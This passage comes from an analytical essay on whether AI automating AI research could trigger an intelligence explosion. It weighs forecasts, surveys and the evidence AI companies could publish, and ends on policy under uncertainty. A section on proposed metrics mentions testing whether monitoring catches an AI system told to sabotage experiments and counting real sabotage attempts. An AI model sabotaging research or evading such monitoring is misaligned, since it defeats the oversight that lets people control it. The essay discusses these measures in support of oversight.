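Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so researchers have to estimate the shrinking human share indirectly. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of about 3.5, well above 1. The weak point is the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may take an expert only an afternoon, but companies still leave most of it to people.

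The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold, which in continuous rates gives

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The relevant measure of efficiency is the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. The only direct estimate comes from the prices of a small number of open models and puts efficiency growth at 3.2-fold a year. Used alone, it would raise the ratio to about 1.4, but Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training. On the other hand, if research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the ratio would fall to 0.84.

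When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing how fast research input grows would remove 11 per cent. Knowing exactly how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none, although they are one of the most closely watched numbers in AI.

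The model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop an explosion it predicts. It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make an explosion more likely.

### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's doubts

Cotra thinks the speed-up at Anthropic could compound very quickly. If AI already lets researchers do what used to be a year's work in about a month, better models should shorten that time further, and faster research should bring those models sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows progress, 2027 will bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast starts from the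 same METR estimate, so it is not independent support.

In September, Naam used Cunningham and colleagues' model to conclude that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that large figures for AI use translate into much smaller gains in progress, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. A loop that weak has a product of 0.1 to 0.2, which would mean that the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 raised research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold. That is lower than the poll suggests but still plausible, since a fourfold uplift would raise effort 1.6-fold if labour counted for a third of it.

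Naam and Cotra both accept that ideas get harder to find, but they differ over how much research effort each improvement in AI will add. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, gaining ten ECI points from better algorithms alone requires algorithms 4.7 times as efficient, so research effort must also grow 4.7-fold to keep progress from slowing. If research effort grew by 9 per cent with each point, it would grow only 2.4-fold over the ten points. At the rate Naam's estimate implies, it would grow 1.2- to 1.4-fold. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that it will grow more than 4.7-fold, and will keep doing so as the models improve.

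Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. The best objection is METR's finding, which came out almost six weeks after his essay. Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 for the loop's product means the loop would raise the pace of progress by only 11 to 25 per cent in the long run. If AI accounts for most of a near doubling in that pace, and the faster pace lasts, the product is probably about 0.4. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Naam's estimate therefore looks too low for Anthropic in late 2026, but a product of 0.4 still supports his main conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

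Cotra's argument depends on an uplift of around 10, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that it is anywhere near that large. He calculates that if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of headcount or 30 per cent of their team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, those answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

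The comparison with GPT-5.2 understates AI's contribution because that model was already helping researchers, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3. But the gap between 1.3 and the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's poll is a good reason not to base a forecast on the poll. If uplift is much lower than 10, something else must explain part of Anthropic's speed-up, and Tadepalli suggests faster growth in experimental compute. If he is right, extrapolating the speed-up also assumes that Anthropic can keep adding chips faster than before.

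Tadepalli also makes an objection that would hold even if the uplift were 10. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but superintelligence also requires abilities in fields where data are scarce and results are hard to check. METR's report gives someone who already expected AI to stall in those fields no reason to change their view.

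## Combining the evidence into a probability

Cotra, Naam and Tadepalli disagree about particular steps in the self-improvement loop, but a donor or minister who has to act needs a probability for the whole loop. Mistakes in combining the steps can easily make that probability too high or too low.

### Five likely steps

Suppose an explosion needs five things to go right. AI systems have to take over nearly all AI research, their work has to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas, there have to be enough chips for experiments, each cycle has to be short enough, and software has to have plenty of room left to improve. With an invented probability of 0.8 for each, the chance that all five go right is

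0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If the argument has five steps and each has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the explosion has a probability of 0.33. Someone who thinks every step likely should then bet against it. Small changes in the estimates also matter, since 0.7 a step gives 0.17 and 0.9 gives 0.59. A critic who divides the same argument into ten steps and still assigns 0.8 to each gets 0.11.

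Multiplying like this is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at the others. They probably aren't. For example, nobody knows how well small experiments will predict the results of large training runs. If the predictions are good, AI systems can test ideas with less compute, companies need fewer chips, and cycles take less time. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a three-in-four chance of this, that it would raise the probability of every step to 0.95, and that otherwise each step has a probability of only 0.35. Each step alone still has a probability of 0.8, but the chance that all five succeed is now 0.58. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 0.8.

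One step being true can also make another less likely, in which case 0.33 is too high. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that AI research mostly consists of scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with little need for brilliant ideas. If so, the research would be easier to automate, but progress would depend more on chips.

The safe method is to estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. In the example with small experiments, these probabilities are 0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95. They rise because each success makes it more likely that small experiments are a good guide. Multiplying them gives the probability that all five steps succeed, however the steps are related.

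### Other routes

The five steps describe an explosion from software alone, so showing that one of them will fail rules out only that route. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying the links along each path and then adding the results. If more capable models contributed 0.7 and cheaper models 0.4 (both figures are invented), neither path would be strong enough alone, but the total of 1.1 would be above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

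Probabilities need a different sum. Suppose software alone has a 0.33 chance of producing an explosion. When it fails, a wider loop through chip production and company revenue has a 0.15 chance. The total is then

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.15 ≈ 0.43

The 0.15 should be low if the same obstacle, such as a task that only people can do, would block both routes. The wider loop may also be useless to an argument about speed, because a loop that needs new factories could give regulators years of warning.

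### From the premise to the conclusion

Suppose that an explosion has a probability of 0.3, that some harmful outcome has a probability of 0.6 if the explosion happens, and that it has a probability of 0.1 otherwise. These numbers are again invented. The outcome's overall probability is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

Treating the explosion as certain would put the probability of harm at 0.6, and that error can change which policy looks best. Suppose a foundation could fund only one of two programmes. An emergency programme would cut the probability of harm from 0.6 to 0.3 in an explosion but would not help otherwise. A general programme would cut it from 0.6 to 0.45 in an explosion and from 0.1 to 0.02 otherwise.

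| | Reduction if the explosion is certain | Reduction if its probability is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| General programme | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If we assume an explosion will happen, the emergency programme looks twice as good as the alternative, but at a probability of 0.3 it is slightly worse. The ranking changes at about 0.35, so the foundation only needs to know whether the probability of an explosion is above or below that figure. A sceptic who assumes that no explosion will come can get this wrong as easily as someone who assumes that one will.

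### *AI 2027* and what followed

A detailed story can feel more probable than a bare prediction, although each added detail can only make it less probable. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman around 2027. They wrote it one period at a time and gave it two endings, a race and a slowdown. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was the single year they had considered most likely and that their medians were somewhat later.

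The most likely year for an event can still have a low probability. If an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening before 2027, 18 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of the event happening by the end of that year is only 23 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved back to 2028 before publication.

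The forecasts have changed considerably since. By early 2026 Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in late 2029, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought that forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because models' time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also admitted that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder.

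Then METR published its estimate for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. On this measure *AI 2027* has done well so far, though its later and more dramatic steps remain untested. The comparison also depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3-fold, and if AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, the figure would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7.

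The team's formal model was much less accurate than its story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. That date therefore comes from runs that were rare in a model that had just failed to predict the present, and they say they have no firm explanation for the failure. Their other methods mostly give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

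They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Who forecast what

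Most published forecasts are not about an intelligence explosion. METR (2025) came close in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, whether *effective compute* would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines bigger training runs with better algorithms, so doubling the compute used and halving the compute the algorithms need counts as fourfold growth.

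The experts gave this threefold acceleration a median probability of 20 per cent and the superforecasters 8 per cent. When METR asked them to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. For every extreme event they considered, such as a doubling of world energy use within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Combining one group's probability of an explosion with the other's probability of harm would therefore give a result that neither group believes.

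METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey predates the models and measurements of 2026. A threefold pace is also well short of the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' example.

In May 2026 Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a probability of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports his estimate of 30 per cent by 2027. Clark relies on broad trends in public benchmarks, such as the rise in scores on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. He also cites less favourable evidence from a test of fine-tuning small models, on which the best AI systems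 scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, against 51 per cent for the versions tuned by human researchers.

Clark's forecast is about automation, which could arrive without an intelligence explosion. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas and that uncreative systems could still improve themselves, but more slowly than creative ones.

The larger surveys ask about still other events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its 2025 white paper of the same name covers 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system that beats nine out of ten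 professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If panellists do come to agree by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The post's heading omits this "if" and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Multiplying the medians gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, though medians from a group do not combine exactly. An earlier LEAP result caused a worse misunderstanding. The experts' 23 per cent for "rapid" progress by 2030 was a prediction of how panellists would vote, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented it as a probability. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected.

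AI Impacts asked about the explosion more directly in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, where some participants estimated how likely it was that the intelligence explosion argument is "about right". In the version they read, AI does nearly all research and development, and within five years the feedback greatly speeds up technological progress. Their answers are about what would follow from this automation and don't include the chance that it happens. Such long-range forecasts can also be unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of AI automating all human occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

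| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years before 2029 | 20% |
| Ten superforecasters surveyed by METR | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that general AI exists | 80% |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
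| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

These figures aren't comparable, so averaging them would be meaningless, but two of them can reasonably be combined. Clark gave automation a probability of 0.6, and METR's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Multiplying 0.6 by a conditional probability of at least 0.5 gives at least 0.3. However, Clark's event and METR's condition are defined differently, the estimates come from different people, and the result is for a threefold acceleration, which could also happen without full automation.

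Past accuracy is of limited help in choosing between forecasters. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. A reader replied that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, 3 of which earlier models had already solved between them. The experts still underestimated progress, but forecasts of benchmark scores may be weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted the year's progress about equally well.

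### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.2 to an intelligence explosion, then reads about a finding that is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. Their probability should rise to 0.43. If they read about the same finding in three articles and count it as three independent findings, they will wrongly raise it to 0.87.

It is easy to count METR's report on Anthropic more than once, because Cotra, Linch, and Lifland and colleagues all extrapolate from it. Several of Lifland and colleagues' methods rely on METR's estimate, and another extends a graph of automation levels that Anthropic released, so the methods are less independent than they look. A further method, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if software alone can produce an explosion. The model assumes this condition, so it can't be evidence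 that the condition holds. Mowshowitz makes a related point about people who changed their forecasts sharply in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a fast internal pace for months, so anyone who had already taken this into account had less reason to change.

The technical papers also share authors. Parker Whitfill, one of the nine authors on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, also co-wrote the main estimates of r and the main study of compute bottlenecks. Whitfill and Cunningham work at METR, which helped fund Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and that paper's calibration uses Anthropic's staff poll. Davidson and Eth co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and Chan commented on a draft of Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Shared authorship hasn't produced a single view, since Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but it means several papers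 could contain the same mistake.

Many of these people have a stake in the answer. Chan's co-authors include Clark and the economist Anton Korinek, who also has an Anthropic affiliation, as well as staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. A company that seems close to automating its research may attract investors and talented staff, but it may also face stricter rules, so its interests could bias its statements either way. Clark treats the vast sums invested in automating AI research as a reason to expect progress, but they also give many people a reason to want to believe in it. Lifland and colleagues are campaigning for a pause, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away, co-founded the AI company Mechanize. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but a figure deserves more trust when people with different interests have checked it.

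Some of the evidence is independent. The records of chips and crops that Bloom and colleagues used did not come from AI companies' internal figures. Ho and Whitfill's counts of published papers are separate from the data METR saw at Anthropic, even though Whitfill now works at METR. METR's trials with open-source developers and OpenAI's survey of its own researchers are both separate from Anthropic's polls, although staff at OpenAI and Anthropic may overestimate their gains in the same way.

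These independent sources disagree much more than the articles based on METR's report do. The trials and OpenAI's survey suggest far smaller gains from AI than Anthropic's polls do, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a range is more honest than a single figure. If the probability of an explosion in the foundation's example is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of the harmful outcome is between 0.15 and 0.35, and the foundation cannot yet tell which programme is better.

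## What evidence would be needed

The foundation could choose between its two programmes if it knew whether the probability of an explosion was above about 0.35. A few AI companies hold much of the evidence that would help, and some does not exist because nobody has run the experiment. For each link in the loop, the table lists a useful observation, who could make it, and which results should change a reader's confidence that the loop will accelerate.

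| Link | Observation | Who could make it | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better models add research effort | What teams achieve with a newer and an older model | AI companies | At least 15% more effort per ECI point | Well under 15% per point |
| Research effort brings progress | Growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024, against growth of research inputs | AI companies; outsiders roughly | Efficiency grows faster than inputs | Efficiency grows more slowly |
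| Labour can replace chips | Progress when labour and compute vary separately | AI companies; universities with small models | Ten times the labour brings about three times the progress | Extra labour brings almost nothing |
| Small experiments predict large runs | How ideas rank at small and at full scale | AI companies | The same ideas win at both | The best ideas stand out only at full scale |
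| Data keep up | Old and new model designs, each trained on old and new data | Universities; AI companies | Most gains come from designs | Most gains come from data that people must supply |
| AI takes over the remaining tasks | A task-by-task record of who does the work | AI companies | Planning and judgement pass to AI | The same tasks stay with people through several model generations |
| Many agents can work at once | Progress by 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on one problem | Anyone with the budget | Gains keep growing | Gains level off early |
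| Cycles get shorter | Time from an idea to a better model in use | AI companies | It falls with each generation | It stays at several months |

The 15 per cent threshold in the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and better data on the second link would change it.

### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that companies could measure and share for each part of their condition. They want better figures on algorithmic efficiency because outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much compute went into models released since 2024. If companies published those amounts, anyone could update the older estimate that efficiency triples every year. They also ask for measurements at several model sizes, since a gain that appears only in large runs would help less when the stock of chips is fixed.

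Better estimates of efficiency growth could change the forecast more than anything else on the list. The simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* produced an explosion in 85 per cent of cases when efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth of its range, and in none when it was in the slowest fifth. The four estimates behind that range run from about 9 per cent a year to 3.2-fold a year. A company could narrow the range by comparing how much compute its old and new models need to reach the same score on a test.

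Estimating the return to research also requires knowing how fast research inputs are growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to break down their spending into staff, experiments and the inference that runs AI researchers, and they found no data on inference. Total spending would also help, but only with a price index, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Suppose that in one year a company's spending triples, its inputs become 25 per cent cheaper on average, and efficiency triples. The company is then using four times the inputs, so the return to research is ln(3) / ln(4), or about 0.8. An estimate based on spending alone would be 1.

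OpenAI's disclosure of September 2026 gives a first indication of how much inference its researchers use. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. But these figures use OpenAI's customer prices, which may be well above its own costs, and its "researchers" include some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Without matching figures for salaries and experiments, nobody can work out what share of research spending goes to inference.

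Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI also reported that attendance fell during 2026, that one team stopped holding them, and that posts in a main internal support channel declined. Optimism about AI is less likely to distort these records than to distort survey answers, but the records cover only one bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know what share of technical advances AI produces. A simple count would give equal weight to a change that saves 1 per cent of training compute and one that saves 50 per cent, so companies should weight each advance by the compute it saves. Companies would also need a rule for assigning credit when a person chose the problem and an agent found the answer. The share would not show whether progress had sped up, even if it reached 100 per cent.

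Anthropic's September figures measure AI's share of the work rather than the advances made. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals. Chan and colleagues describe the 26 per cent reached in August as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision, whereas a news report said Claude led that share and did nothing with full autonomy. These descriptions may be compatible, but to check, readers need the rating scale and the rating for each category. The ratings would also show which tasks remain with people. Tadepalli had to infer this from the length of test tasks.

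How much a more capable model adds to research is the hardest link to measure. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which some teams would get a newer model than others. If the two models were only one ECI point apart, the trial would have to be very large. METR's first trial with developers had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and distinguishing a 15 per cent gain from a 9 per cent one takes a margin of about 3. Because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the trial would need nearly 40 times as much data as METR's.

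If the models were ten points apart, the difference would be easy to see, but many researchers would object to using such an old model, and an average over that gap could hide a recent rise. The trial would also have to measure what whole teams achieve, not just how much time researchers save.

### Experiments on data, labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill think that theory and historical statistics have yielded most of what they can, and that we would now learn more from experiments. They want to know how much software progress comes from better data. A research group could test this by training an old model design on new data and a new design on old data, then comparing the results. If data explained most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. A university could afford to do this with small models, but the results might differ for large ones.

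Another proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This would address the central dispute about compute, but a full test needs a training run as large as those of the leading companies, so very few organisations could pay for it. Those companies could provide part of the answer at little extra cost by using their small experiments to predict the results of each large run they already planned, and recording the predictions beforehand.

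To find out how far labour can replace chips, Ho and Whitfill would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would randomly vary both labour and compute. Random assignment is the best design for today's research teams, but it also diverts the most people and chips from a company's own priorities. The experiment would also need many teams, because research results depend so much on luck.

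AI agents could stand in for the researchers at much lower cost. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, the agents used about $18,000 of compute. A company could run a similar project four times: once as before, once with twice the agent labour, once with twice the experimental compute, and once with both doubled. The set would cost about $108,000, and ten sets about $1.1 million. Agents have different strengths from people, so the results might not apply to human teams, but this hardly matters for a fully automated loop, where agents would do the research. A more serious weakness is that small projects cannot show what happens if experiments must grow with the largest training runs to remain useful.

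A survey could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. It would cost almost nothing, but doubling is too small a change to reveal much. The table shows how much research effort would grow if only labour increased, with labour weighted one-third and compute two-thirds.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
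|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times |
| 2.58 | 1.30 times | 3.2 times |

Few managers could say whether twice the staff would bring 20 or 30 per cent more progress. Asking about ten times the staff would distinguish the two cases better, but few managers have seen a team grow that much with the same chips. But a company can run ten times as many agents. Ten sets of the agent experiment with tenfold instead of twofold increases would cost about $4 million.

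### Fourteen metrics and what governments could require

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, many of which concern *oversight*, meaning how well people understand and control the research. For example, companies would test whether their monitoring catches an AI system instructed to sabotage experiments, and would count real sabotage attempts. The oversight metrics matter for safety, but they provide little evidence about whether progress will accelerate.

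The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score is the most direct measure of the pace of progress, but it does not show whether AI, better data or larger training runs caused the fall. To track automation, software could classify how researchers spend their working day, and companies could report how they divide their compute, what share of their research spending goes on compute, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

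Each of these measures is ambiguous on its own. Compute's share of spending rises when AI replaces staff, but also when a company buys more chips. A fall in the number of researchers would suggest automation, but a rise would not rule it out, because people can become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them. The clearest test of full automation in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* compares AI working alone with teams of people and AI. If the mixed teams do no better across a wide range of research tasks, people no longer add anything to those tasks.

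The easiest metrics to publish are often the least informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates benchmark results and staff surveys as highly feasible and not very sensitive, but benchmarks leave out much of real research and surveys are subjective. Data on how far AI shapes decisions about training runs and the division of compute would reveal more about who runs the research, but the paper rates this data as highly sensitive. It suggests that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But if one of five equally weighted companies doubled its pace, the industry average would rise by only 20 per cent, so a regulator needs each company's figures to spot an acceleration that starts at one company.

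Chan and colleagues urge governments to consider making reports compulsory for AI companies. Companies would report how they divide research spending and how much compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit them, so that governments can judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. They would also report AI's share of research contributions and gains in algorithmic efficiency, so that governments can detect the start of one. The reports would also cover incidents and how companies decide to expand their internal use of AI researchers. Existing rules, including laws in California and New York, either do not adequately cover AI used in a company's own research or do not specify which indicators the company must report.

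### What makes evidence independent

A company that chooses the measure, collects the data and writes the summary can mislead readers without publishing a false number, so outsiders need to choose some of the questions and examine the underlying records. Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside certain companies, and compare them to the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. A resident auditor can notice when a company drops a measure that has become embarrassing, which a visiting auditor might miss.

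Readers also need to know what a company has held back. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, METR tries to mark every conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the February report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not assess whether leaving that material out was appropriate. A report can therefore withhold most of its evidence without redacting any passages. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative material in METR's November assessment. A second evaluator with the same access as METR could at least say whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.

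Before they see the results, analysts should announce when they will assume the trend changes, which benchmarks and models they will include, and how difficult they assume the hardest tasks are. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how much the assumed date of the change matters in Anthropic's own capability index. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, progress speeds up 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changes at Opus 4.6, the next break that Anthropic tried, progress speeds up 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The larger speedup depends on a jump of about eight points within two months.

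The result should then hold at a second company, because a faster pace at only one might come from a training method that its rivals lack. OpenAI currently reports agent-hours and task success, while Anthropic reports how much of the work Claude leads, so neither set of figures can be used to check the other. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so it could realistically repeat its Anthropic study at another company.

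Outsiders can gather some evidence without any company's permission. Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest sign of acceleration, and reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index, whereas Anthropic's index shows a jump. Todd also watches the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Because the price would also rise if customers simply wanted more AI, an increase proves little by itself, though it can support other evidence.

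### Which results would be enough

Nobody needs more evidence that AI contributes to AI research. The stronger versions of the claim call for different results.

| Version | Result that would make it an established premise | Result that should make a believer give it up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all of the research | At two companies, people add nothing to any stage of the research, including the choice of problems | Several generations of better models leave the same tasks with people |
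| Progress has accelerated across the industry | Evaluators find a faster pace at several companies, using methods fixed in advance | New models return to the old trend, or the faster pace appears at only one company |
| The acceleration sustains itself | The pace keeps rising over several generations after analysts subtract the effect of extra staff and chips | Repeated trials put the strength of the loop well below 1, with no upward trend |
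| Years of progress fit into months | All of the above, with short cycles and evidence of room for many more doublings | Progress on fixed chips levels off however many agents work on it, and hardware cannot grow fast enough to help |
| AI becomes a general superintelligence | AI outdoes the best experts even in fields where no program can check the answers | Years of faster progress on checkable tasks bring little improvement elsewhere |

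The last column works only for claims with a date or a threshold. Believers should state in advance the model score or year by which they expect the loop to reach a strength of 1, and sceptics should state what result they would count as an acceleration.

A single good study can change a decision even if it does not settle whether an explosion is coming. Suppose, using invented figures, that the foundation puts the probability of an explosion at 30 per cent before a company runs the trial of extra capability. Suppose also that the chance of a gain above the threshold is 60 per cent if an explosion is coming and 20 per cent if not. A gain above the threshold would raise the foundation's probability to 56 per cent, which favours the emergency programme, and a gain below it would lower the probability to 18 per cent, which favours the general one.

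### Evidence that arrives late

The most conclusive evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration is a pace of progress that keeps rising, but this can be observed only once the acceleration is under way. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress reaches ten times today's pace after 17 months, and an observer could first see software quality double faster than before after about eight months. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 12 weeks from start to publication. A study of the same length that began at the eight-month mark would be published after nearly 11 months, only about six months before the pace reached ten times today's.

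Even that timetable assumes very accurate measurement. If r were 0.8, the second doubling would take 5.2 months instead of 3.4, and current estimates of efficiency growth differ by far more than that. One short doubling might also reflect a temporary acceleration, so a careful evaluator would want to see another. Companies may become less willing to share data just as the data become more informative, because they have good reason to hide a method that greatly speeds up research from their rivals.

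Companies could gather much of the evidence now by publishing their spending, comparing newer models with older ones, and testing larger groups of agents. This would help show whether a self-improvement loop would accelerate. It cannot show how long high returns would last once software is hundreds of times as efficient, because nobody can study that research before it happens. Waiting for certainty therefore means deciding late, but that does not settle how to act before then.

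Some evidence will also become harder to collect. METR expects developers to grow more reluctant to work without AI as the tools improve, which makes trials that use a no-AI control group less valid. Comparisons between models will remain possible only if companies keep the old ones running. A company that wants to know in 2028 how much its models have added to research will need today's models, today's test problems and a record of how long its staff take to solve those problems.

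## Policy and funding while the claim is unsettled

A government that waits for conclusive evidence of an intelligence explosion will probably get it too late to use. People can prepare for an explosion without believing that one is coming. A family that doesn't expect a flood may still insure its house against one, because it thinks a flood is likely enough, and would be costly enough, to justify the premium.

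### How much evidence a decision needs

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence scientists need before they accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. Someone who certifies that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should be much surer than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

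*Inductive risk* is the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the choices scientists make during research. One of her examples was studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists had to classify tissue samples that were hard to read. Counting doubtful samples as cancerous raised the risk of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raised the risk of missing a real danger. Analysts of AI progress face similar choices. METR, for example, has to assume how hard the hardest test tasks are.

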